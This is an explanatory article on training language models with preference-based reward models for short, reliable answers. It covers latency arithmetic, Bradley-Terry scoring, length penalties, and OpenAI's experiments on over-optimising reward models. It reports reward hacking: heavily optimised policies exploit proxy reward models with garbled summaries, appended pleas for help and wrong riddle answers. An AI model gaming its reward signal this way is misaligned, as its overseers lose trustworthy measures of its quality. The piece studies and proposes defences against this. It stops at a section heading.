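# Training language models for short, reliable answers with preference-based reward models

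## How preferences, speed and reliability become a training signal

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, and usually then to imitate good answers. In preference training, which comes next, people or a model standing in for them mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such judgments to give any answer a single score, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. At this stage researchers call the language model the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The reference model is the copy saved before preference training began. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.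 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that part of its appeal is that people often find it easier to compare two answers than experts do to write a good one.

Many tasks also require answers to be fast and reliable. A judgment that one answer is better than another doesn't account for speed or reliability unless someone includes them, and to do that, a developer needs to quantify both.

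### What an answer costs in time

Latency is the time from a request to a usable answer. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, divide the work into a prefill phase, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces its first token, and a decode phase, in which it produces the remaining tokens one by one. That gives a simple sum:

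latency = time to first token + (output tokens × time per output token)

*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) averages the time per token over the gaps between tokens, so strictly this time should be multiplied by one less than the number of tokens, but the difference is negligible for an answer of ordinary length. Suppose a model takes 0.3 seconds to start answering and then generates 50 tokens a second. An answer of 60 tokens takes 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 seconds, and one of 200 tokens takes 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 seconds. *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (2024) sampled 100 outputs of under 512 tokens from each of several models and also found that latency rose linearly with output length, while prompt length had only a slight effect.

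Training can change one term of the sum, the number of output tokens. The time to first token depends on the length of the prompt, the size of the model and the computing capacity of the hardware, according to *SARA* (2026), and also includes any wait in a queue. Shorter answers may reduce that wait a little, since they free the machine sooner. The time per token also depends on hardware and serving. Engineers can reduce it by storing the model's weights at lower precision, or by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*, found that such measures mostly reduced accuracy only slightly. However, one low-precision format lost 15 to 25 per cent on hard mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, and two others preserved accuracy but nearly doubled the total time.

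The time saved by brevity therefore depends on the task. In the production records that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the median code request to Microsoft's Azure service had 1,928 tokens of prompt and 8 of output. At the assumed speed, those 8 tokens take 0.16 seconds, about half of the assumed start, so training for brevity will save little. Brevity can save much more in reasoning models, which write a long chain of working, often hidden from the user, before the answer. Li and colleagues accordingly measure the time to the first *visible* token. If 500 hidden tokens precede a 60-token answer, the user in the example waits about 10 seconds before any text appears. The hidden tokens count as length, and training can reduce their number.

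What counts as "usable" also depends on who is waiting. Agrawal and colleagues judge code completion by the time to the last token, because half an answer has limited use, and conversation by the time to the first token and a steady flow after it. They put typical reading speed at about 6 tokens a second. At that speed, a person needs 10 seconds to read 60 tokens and 33 to read 200, so a short answer saves a human reader far more reading time than generation time.

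### What reliability consists of

Reliability is harder to define, because the word is used for at least four quantities. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. If the model may decline to answer, the error rate among answered questions also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the complement of this rate, the probability that an answer is correct given that the model chose to answer. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, its accuracy is 72 per cent and its error rate among answered questions is 10 per cent. A second model that answers all 100 and gets 80 right has an accuracy of 80 per cent and an error rate of 20 per cent. Which model deserves more trust depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether the person asking can get an answer elsewhere.

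A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 in 100 of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Consistency between runs also matters, because a policy samples its answers and can answer the same question differently each time. Two models can both score 90 per cent, one because it answers every question correctly nine times in ten, the other because it always fails on the same tenth of the questions. Asking the questions again exposes only the first model's errors.

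### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt with the better one marked. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators judge each pair on a six-point scale, which ran from one answer being much better to the other being much better. Annotators could not choose a tie, but a seventh option covered pairs in which neither answer was valid. The researchers kept the three closest judgments on each pair, dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even these were far apart, and dropped another 22 per cent whose average was zero, favouring neither answer. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise comes from discarding pairs and judgments that showed disagreement. This filtering makes the signal cleaner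 but also removes close calls, which may well include choices between a short, adequate answer and a long, thorough one.

Most reward models turn pairs into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference of their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 50 per cent at a difference of zero and 88 per cent at a difference of 2.

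In an invented example, an ambulance dispatcher asks a model which nearby hospital can take a patient with burns. Answer A, at 60 tokens, names the hospital and the entrance to use. Answer B, at 180 tokens, gives the same information, adds a fallback and explains the ranking. A reward model trained on general preferences scores A at 2.0 and B at 2.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference of 0.8 means that raters would prefer B about 69 per cent of the time.

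Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is −log P(preferred answer beats the other). If the rater chose B, the loss on this pair is 0.37; if the rater chose A, it is 1.17, and training pushes the scores towards ranking A above B. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. This raised their model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 choices between a good answer and a worse one.

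The formula uses only differences between scores, so comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the predicted preference between them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy also stays the same, so the ambiguity doesn't harm training. However, it limits how scores can be used outside training. A 2.8 on the dispatcher's question and a 2.8 on a question about drug doses need not indicate equal quality, and comparisons alone don't justify a rule such as "withhold any answer that scores below 1".

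### Raising the score while staying close to the reference model

Training the policy to maximise the score and nothing else goes wrong, since the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and beyond a certain point higher scores stop bringing better answers (over-optimisation). The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for drift:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

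The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The charge also preserves variety in the answers, Rafailov and colleagues note, where an unrestrained policy might collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. The objective has an exact solution:

best policy's probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

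Z is a number, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, then with β = 1 the best policy gives B about 2.2 times as often as A, and with β = 0.1 about 3,000 times as often. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, if that model almost never answers in 60 tokens, short answers need a large reward advantage before they become common.

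Developers can't compute Z in practice because it sums over every possible answer, so they approximate the solution in other ways. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. The system samples n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Researchers commonly calculate the method's KL divergence from the reference model as log(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can differ greatly from this formula. Best-of-n also delays the response, because even if the system generates all n answers in parallel, it has to finish and score them before the user sees the first word.

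GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) changes the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a form of reinforcement learning that uses fewer computing resources because it needs no extra network to estimate how good an answer should be. For each question, the policy produces a group of answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and the reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. The loss also includes a KL term. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the groups are large because an answer's advantage depends entirely on comparison with the others in its group.

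When a group contains only two distinct rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between them, as He and colleagues show. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, the wrong ones receive an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. Most groups in their training runs held only one or two distinct rewards, so raising the penalty for errors would have changed little. To fix this, they subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation.

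Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the exact solution to express the reward as β × log(policy probability / reference probability) plus a term in Z. The Z terms cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared, leaving a Bradley-Terry loss that uses the policy's own probabilities in place of scores. Training then needs only a fixed file of preference pairs, but nobody judges the answers the policy produces later in training. *DeepSeekMath* tests the effect of this indirectly. It fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, sampled either once from the starting model or repeatedly from the model as it changed. The two versions performed about equally well early on, but the one trained on fresh answers was clearly better later. The experiment did not use DPO, but DPO in its basic form also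 relies on old samples.

### Four ways to write a requirement into the reward

The developer has to specify the requirement, because none of these methods supplies it. This can be done through the raters' instructions and the choice of answer pairs, separate scores for separate qualities, a length penalty, or a constraint that training has to satisfy.

The simplest method is to change the raters' instructions. If raters are told that they are judging for a dispatcher with a caller on the line, A may win the comparison that it lost above, and the reward model then learns the requirement with no change to the training code. The choice of pairs matters just as much. Reward models tend to favour longer answers whatever their quality (length bias), so the data need pairs in which a short answer rightly wins. They also need pairs in which a short answer is wrong and loses, or the reward model will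 learn to reward shortness in itself. Plain DPO learns only from the pairs, so the preference data are the natural place to express the requirement. The weakness of this approach is that raters must weigh every quality in a single judgment. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the tension between the two confused people who had to settle it in one ranking. Speed and thoroughness conflict in much the same way, and once raters have combined them, the developer cannot change their relative weight without collecting new judgments.

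Rating each attribute of an answer separately allows the training signal to weight them differently. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. A reward model trained on it predicts all five ratings, and a weighted sum combines them into one score. For their largest model the weights were 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. With these weights, verbosity has to fall by more than two points to offset a one-point loss in correctness.

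There is no reason to use that exchange rate for a dispatcher, because the team chose the weights that did best on RewardBench, which doesn't measure latency, and helpfulness alone scored only 1 per cent lower. The verbosity rating is also an opinion about wordiness rather than a count of tokens, and annotators agreed on it much less (0.548) than on correctness (0.793). Still, the design lets the developer change a weight without collecting new ratings. A rating on a fixed scale also records the level of an attribute, not just the difference between two responses, so scores on different prompts are at least meant to be comparable. Predicting all five attributes reduces accuracy only slightly. In the later comparison by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, a model that did so scored 92.4 on RewardBench, against 93.0 for one that predicted only helpfulness.

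With a length penalty, the reward is the quality score minus a set amount for each token. The dispatcher's two answers show the effect of this penalty.

| Price per 100 tokens | Answer A (60 tokens) | Answer B (180 tokens) | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | B |
| 0.67 | 1.6 | 1.6 | tie |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | A |

The two answers tie at a length penalty of 0.67 points per 100 tokens, where the penalty on the 120 extra tokens equals the 0.8 points they add. Bradley-Terry scores help in judging whether a penalty is sensible, because a one-point lead corresponds to winning 73 per cent of comparisons. At 1 point per 100 tokens, an extra 100 tokens must therefore win over roughly three raters in four to offset the penalty. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, this penalty amounts to half a point per second. If the operator moves to hardware twice as fast, it amounts to a full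 point per second, and the policy will go on leaving out material that the dispatcher now has time for.

With that length penalty, A scores 0.4 points higher than B. If β = 1 and the reference model gives both equally often, the best policy would give A only about one and a half times as often as B, whereas best-of-n would always choose A over B when the sample contained both. In GRPO, the size of the penalty cancels out when all the answers in a group have the same quality score, by the same algebra that He and colleagues applied to errors. Doubling the penalty doubles both the distance of each answer from the average and the standard deviation, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a heavy one. Such groups are common when the reward only marks answers right or wrong, and rare when a reward model gives finely graded scores.

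Setting a constraint avoids the trial and error of choosing the length penalty by hand. The developer specifies a target, such as a mean length of at most 100 tokens, and an automatically adjusted multiplier sets the penalty. Suppose the policy chooses only between A and B, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities as before. To average 100 tokens, it must choose A two-thirds of the time, which requires a penalty of 1.24 points per 100 tokens.

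*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind for reasoning models. After each batch of training answers, the multiplier rises if their mean length exceeded the budget and falls if it did not. The method penalises only the tokens over the budget, because a penalty proportional to total length kept rewarding cuts to answers already within budget and drove the policy towards extremely short outputs. It also caps the multiplier, because when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, too high a multiplier would let a short wrong answer outscore a long correct one.

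On four mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way cut its average answer from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while the share of questions it got right on the first attempt fell from 51.06 to 50.28 per cent. That share fell from 38.75 to 34.79 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition problems but rose from 27.62 to 31.76 per cent on the Minerva set. Ordinary GRPO, with no length term, achieved more than half of the saving, reducing the average to 3,484 tokens, but it got fewer questions right (48.40 per cent). Because a budget on the mean still allows individual answers to be long, it suits an operator paying for computing time better than a dispatcher waiting for one reply.

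Training can also constrain reliability and minimise length. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shortens answers while accuracy stays within a set tolerance of the reference model's, and raises the multiplier when accuracy drops below that. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) lowers the length budget while performance stays above a threshold. This approach seems better than constraining length when errors are the main danger, since the developer sets the accuracy that the task needs and accepts the resulting length.

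A limit on the error rate among answered questions needs one more safeguard, because a model that answers nothing makes no errors. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes the same problem in a small model that sorts documents and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. The small model could meet its error limit without doing any useful work by reporting low confidence on every document, so its training includes an extra term to discourage this. A policy that may decline to answer needs a similar safeguard, such as a minimum share of questions it must answer.

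## Two OpenAI experiments on over-optimising a reward model

Two OpenAI experiments showed what happens when training optimises a reward model's score too far. In the first, people rated summaries from a series of policies, each trained harder than the last against the same reward model, and the ratings rose and then fell. In the second, two years later, researchers replaced the people with a large reward model to measure the rise and fall closely and fit formulas to it. The models were small by present standards, but later work still starts from the same set-up.

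### Summaries of fewer than 48 tokens

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with their own summary, marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). From about 3 million posts, the researchers kept 123,169 whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, and they defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. A model that generates 50 tokens a second finishes such a summary in under a second. Because the limit already keeps generation fast, training only has to improve the summary's quality.

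The lower limit kept users' summaries similar in length to those of the trained policies, which tended to write close to the maximum. Otherwise, the researchers could not have separated the effect of length from that of quality. They also found that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor.

The team hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing the post, a rater read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The rater then recorded on a nine-point scale which of two summaries was better and how confident they were. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly from most to least important: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post,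 conciseness and style.

Accuracy came third, and one published comparison, which the researchers chose for its difficulty, suggests that this can lead raters to choose an inaccurate summary. In the original post, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary wrongly states that she has doubts about trying dresses on. The other is entirely accurate but misses her main point. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. If a false statement does more harm than an omission, as it would for the ambulance dispatcher, instructions like these could teach the reward model the wrong preference.

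On a shared set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent. Most pairs received a single judgment. Dropping the less confident judgments generally made this reward model less accurate, although Wang and colleagues later discarded pairs on which their annotators disagreed.

The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons. Both the reward model and the policy started from a supervised model, which had learned only to imitate users' summaries. The policy then trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older reinforcement learning method that needs the extra network GRPO omits. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times larger. The policies improved most on coverage of the post's important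 points.

Part of the gain came from length, because the policies wrote longer summaries than the users did. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the preferred summary from which models wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the ratio to one lowered the policies' success rate by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65 per cent of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

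The ceiling thus kept the summaries short without training the policy to write briefly. The reward model also undervalued cuts, an early sign of length bias. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76 per cent of the time. The larger reward model scored it higher only 63 or 66 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures).

The summary length that the larger policy learned on Reddit was apparently too short for news articles. Without any training on news, it wrote summaries averaging 175 characters, while the reference summaries averaged 314. Raters gave its summaries 5.25 out of 7 and the reference summaries 5.54. Among the policy's news summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher.

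### Human ratings under stronger optimisation

To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and trained policies against it with different values of β, the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the users' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the ratings fell below the reward model's predictions and then declined, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

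The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight published samples contain the phrase "negatively effecting", six describe someone's behaviour as stubborn, and all end in a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still convey the gist of the posts.

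The policy may have produced the pleas because the reward model had learned to associate requests for help with good summaries, so adding one raised the score. About two-thirds of the posts concern relationships, and such posts often end by asking for advice. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, about two-thirds of the time the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added. The 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake only a quarter of the time.

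The reward model's training data also help to explain the collapse. It had learned from about 47,000 comparisons of summaries by users, supervised models and a few lightly optimised policies, none with a KL divergence above 3.2, so its raters had never judged anything like the output of a policy at 250. For the final reward model, the team added comparisons of summaries from policies trained against the earlier one, at divergences of up to 19. The final policies ended at 18 and 14, within the range that people had rated. This evidence is only suggestive, because KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction.

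Over-optimisation also happens with metrics that are not learned, such as ROUGE, which automatically scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. When the researchers used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner and much lower than with any of the reward models. ROUGE matched raters' preferences about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on summaries from the trained policy. The larger reward model's agreement with raters also fell, from about 70 to 62 per cent. Agreement between raters fell too, probably because a better policy's summaries differ less from one another.

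### A large reward model in place of people

Fitting a formula to the rise and fall requires many measurements, and each needs many human judgments because neighbouring policies differ only slightly. To avoid collecting so many judgments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold model and treated its score as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better.

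Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters then learned from 90,000 of these pairs, with the rest held back for testing. The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. The gold model takes the place of the raters who train an ordinary reward model, and the proxy again learns from a limited number of judgments and has less capacity than its judge. Because the judge is now a model, measuring true quality takes only computing time.

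The disadvantage of using a gold model is that it can be wrong too. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the correct one, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures only how far a policy departs from the gold model's preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want.

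### Where the two curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and R the average gain in gold score, in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β how quickly errors reduce it, and each method has its own values for both. The researchers found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory, so the best evidence for them is how well they predict new results. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples per question and then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

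The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence gives the number of samples needed to reach each distance.

| d | KL divergence | Samples per question (n) | Gain in gold score |
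|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

In this example, six samples give 64 per cent of the greatest possible gain, and going from 150 samples to 1,400 adds almost nothing. A service that has to answer quickly would stop long before the peak because of the delay, so over-optimisation is a minor worry for best-of-n at this level of reward model quality. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the optimisation happens before anyone asks a question. Training for longer doesn't in itself slow the answers down, so you can't tell from the finished model's speed that training went too far.

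For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20), with a gain of 1.8. The gain falls to zero at d = 12.2, which is e times the peak distance. With β = 0.2, as in the best-of-n example, the peak would be at d = 55 (a KL divergence of about 3,000), so the same coefficients put the peak at very different distances for the two methods.

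The reinforcement learning curve also declines more gradually. At twice the distance of its peak, it still shows 61 per cent of its greatest gain, whereas the best-of-n curve shows none at twice the distance of its own peak. A developer who tests only the final policy might therefore see a respectable improvement and not learn that an earlier version was better.

KL divergence compares the two methods poorly. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. The methods look more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning has a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first and later reaches a higher peak gold score.

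A developer can use the formulas to estimate the peak without optimising past it. Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives a straight line, R/d = α − βd, so two measurements determine both coefficients. For example, gains of 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2 give α = 1 and β = 0.2, which puts the peak at d = 2.5. For reinforcement learning, R/d is a straight line when plotted against log d. Measurements from human raters would be noisy, so a developer would need more than two, but they could all be taken before the peak.

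### What larger reward models and more data change

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and lost less to over-optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β fall. By the formula above, a small decrease in β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gain there from 1.4 to 1.8.

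The policy's own size had less influence. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the reward model than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with better answers, but its performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A stronger policy therefore didn't exploit the proxy any sooner, although the researchers tested only these two sizes.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data on the coefficients as simply as the effect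 of reward model size.

Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how the amount of training data affects best-of-n with newer models. It used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. The proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers written by a 4-billion-parameter model. The test covered 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

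That is very slow growth. If going from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 adds a certain amount to the best achievable gain, going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds only about nine-tenths of that amount. For the smallest proxy, the rule accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak scores, against 57 per cent for growth in proportion to the data. Growth with the plain logarithm accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the test could not separate it from the rule for this proxy. The square root of the logarithm fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels were free of noise.

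The rule rests on two limits to how much a policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Suppose the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The comparisons then provide no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those compared. The expected maximum of 2M draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. A separate argument limits the gain from a KL divergence of K to σ√(2K), which accounts for the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had observed. The smaller limit applies, so a KL budget much larger than the logarithm of the amount of data adds risk without further gain. Ten times as many comparisons justify roughly 2.3 more units of divergence.

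The theory is a simplification because real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, so the close fit is more surprising than the proof. The researchers increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The benefit may therefore come as much from wider coverage as from the number of comparisons. When they reversed about a third of the labels to add noise, the rule still accounted for 95 to 96 per cent of the variation in peak scores. They used best-of-n and reweighted existing answers according to the exact solution of the standard objective, rather than training a policy, so their budget may not carry over to PPO, which uses far more divergence for the same gain.

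Methods that do without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way at higher KL divergences. Aouad and colleagues credit Rafailov and co-authors with finding the same inverted U in such methods in 2024. DPO's derivation suggests as much, since its loss fits the same preference model to a finite set of pairs, and the implied reward can be as wrong about answers outside that set as an explicit one.

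### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the policy stopped changing sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty, so the effect was like ending training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the apparent and real gain. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

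Whether the gold score eventually falls depends on the kind of error in the reward model. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average. Quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length where it no longer helps.

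The assumption about noise matters too, because a KL penalty may offer no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, the reference model might produce a certain garbled answer once in a million times, and the reward model might mistakenly score it at 10,000 when ordinary answers score about 0. A policy that gave the garbled answer 1 per cent of the time would then have an average reward of 100 and a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million answer would score about 4.8, and giving it 1 per cent of the time would add only 0.05 to the average reward.

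In the standard objective with β = 1, giving the garbled answer every time incurs a penalty of 13.8 points, which outweighs a reward of 4.8 but not one of 10,000. Capping the reward limits the damage. If no answer can score above 5, the best policy gives the garbled answer about once in 6,700 times. A developer can look for such scoring errors by sampling many answers from the reference model and reading the highest-scoring ones.

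### Ensembles, constraints and fresh comparisons

Several reward models are harder to exploit than one if they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. They trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs they reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

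The three rules can favour different answers. Suppose that five reward models score the dispatcher's long answer at 1.2, 2.2, 2.8, 3.4 and 4.4, and that all five score the short one at 2.0. The long answer wins on the mean, 2.8 to 2.0, and still wins, 2.2 to 2.0, if the developer subtracts half the variance. It loses on the lowest score, 1.2 to 2.0. Taking the lowest score protects against an answer that four of the five models overrate, but it can also reject a good answer because one model underrates it.

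With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to any over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. With PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it entirely also took a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its final score was considerably lower.

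Those results support using ensembles for a task that needs speed, since PPO uses the five models only in training and they don't slow down the finished policy. Best-of-n would have to score every candidate five times while the user waits. But Coste and colleagues started all five proxies from the same pretrained model and trained them on the same comparisons. If short answers never won in those comparisons, all five models will probably learn to prefer long ones, and their agreement will make the wrong scores look reliable.

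The developer can also hold the reward at a target instead of maximising it, much as with a length budget. The curves suggest setting the target at the proxy score where true quality peaks. To find that score, the developer needs human ratings, like those Stiennon and colleagues collected, of several policies optimised increasingly strongly against the reward model. The developer has to find it again whenever the reward model, the prompts or the length limit changes.

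Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because they train the reward model on the answers that the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning formula that training a new reward model after each of k equal stages would increase the final gain by βd log k. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, splitting the distance to d = 4.5 into two stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 3.0. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold when the stages become very short. It also leaves α unchanged, so new comparisons would reduce the decline caused by unfamiliar answers but not the part of the score that was noise from the start.

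## Why learned rewards favour long answers, and the attempts to correct it

Policies trained on preferences usually write longer answers than they did before training. In the Reddit experiment, length explained part of the policies' success even under a 48-token limit. Singhal, Xu and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that when answers can be longer, length can account for nearly all of the gain in reward.

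### Splitting the gain in reward

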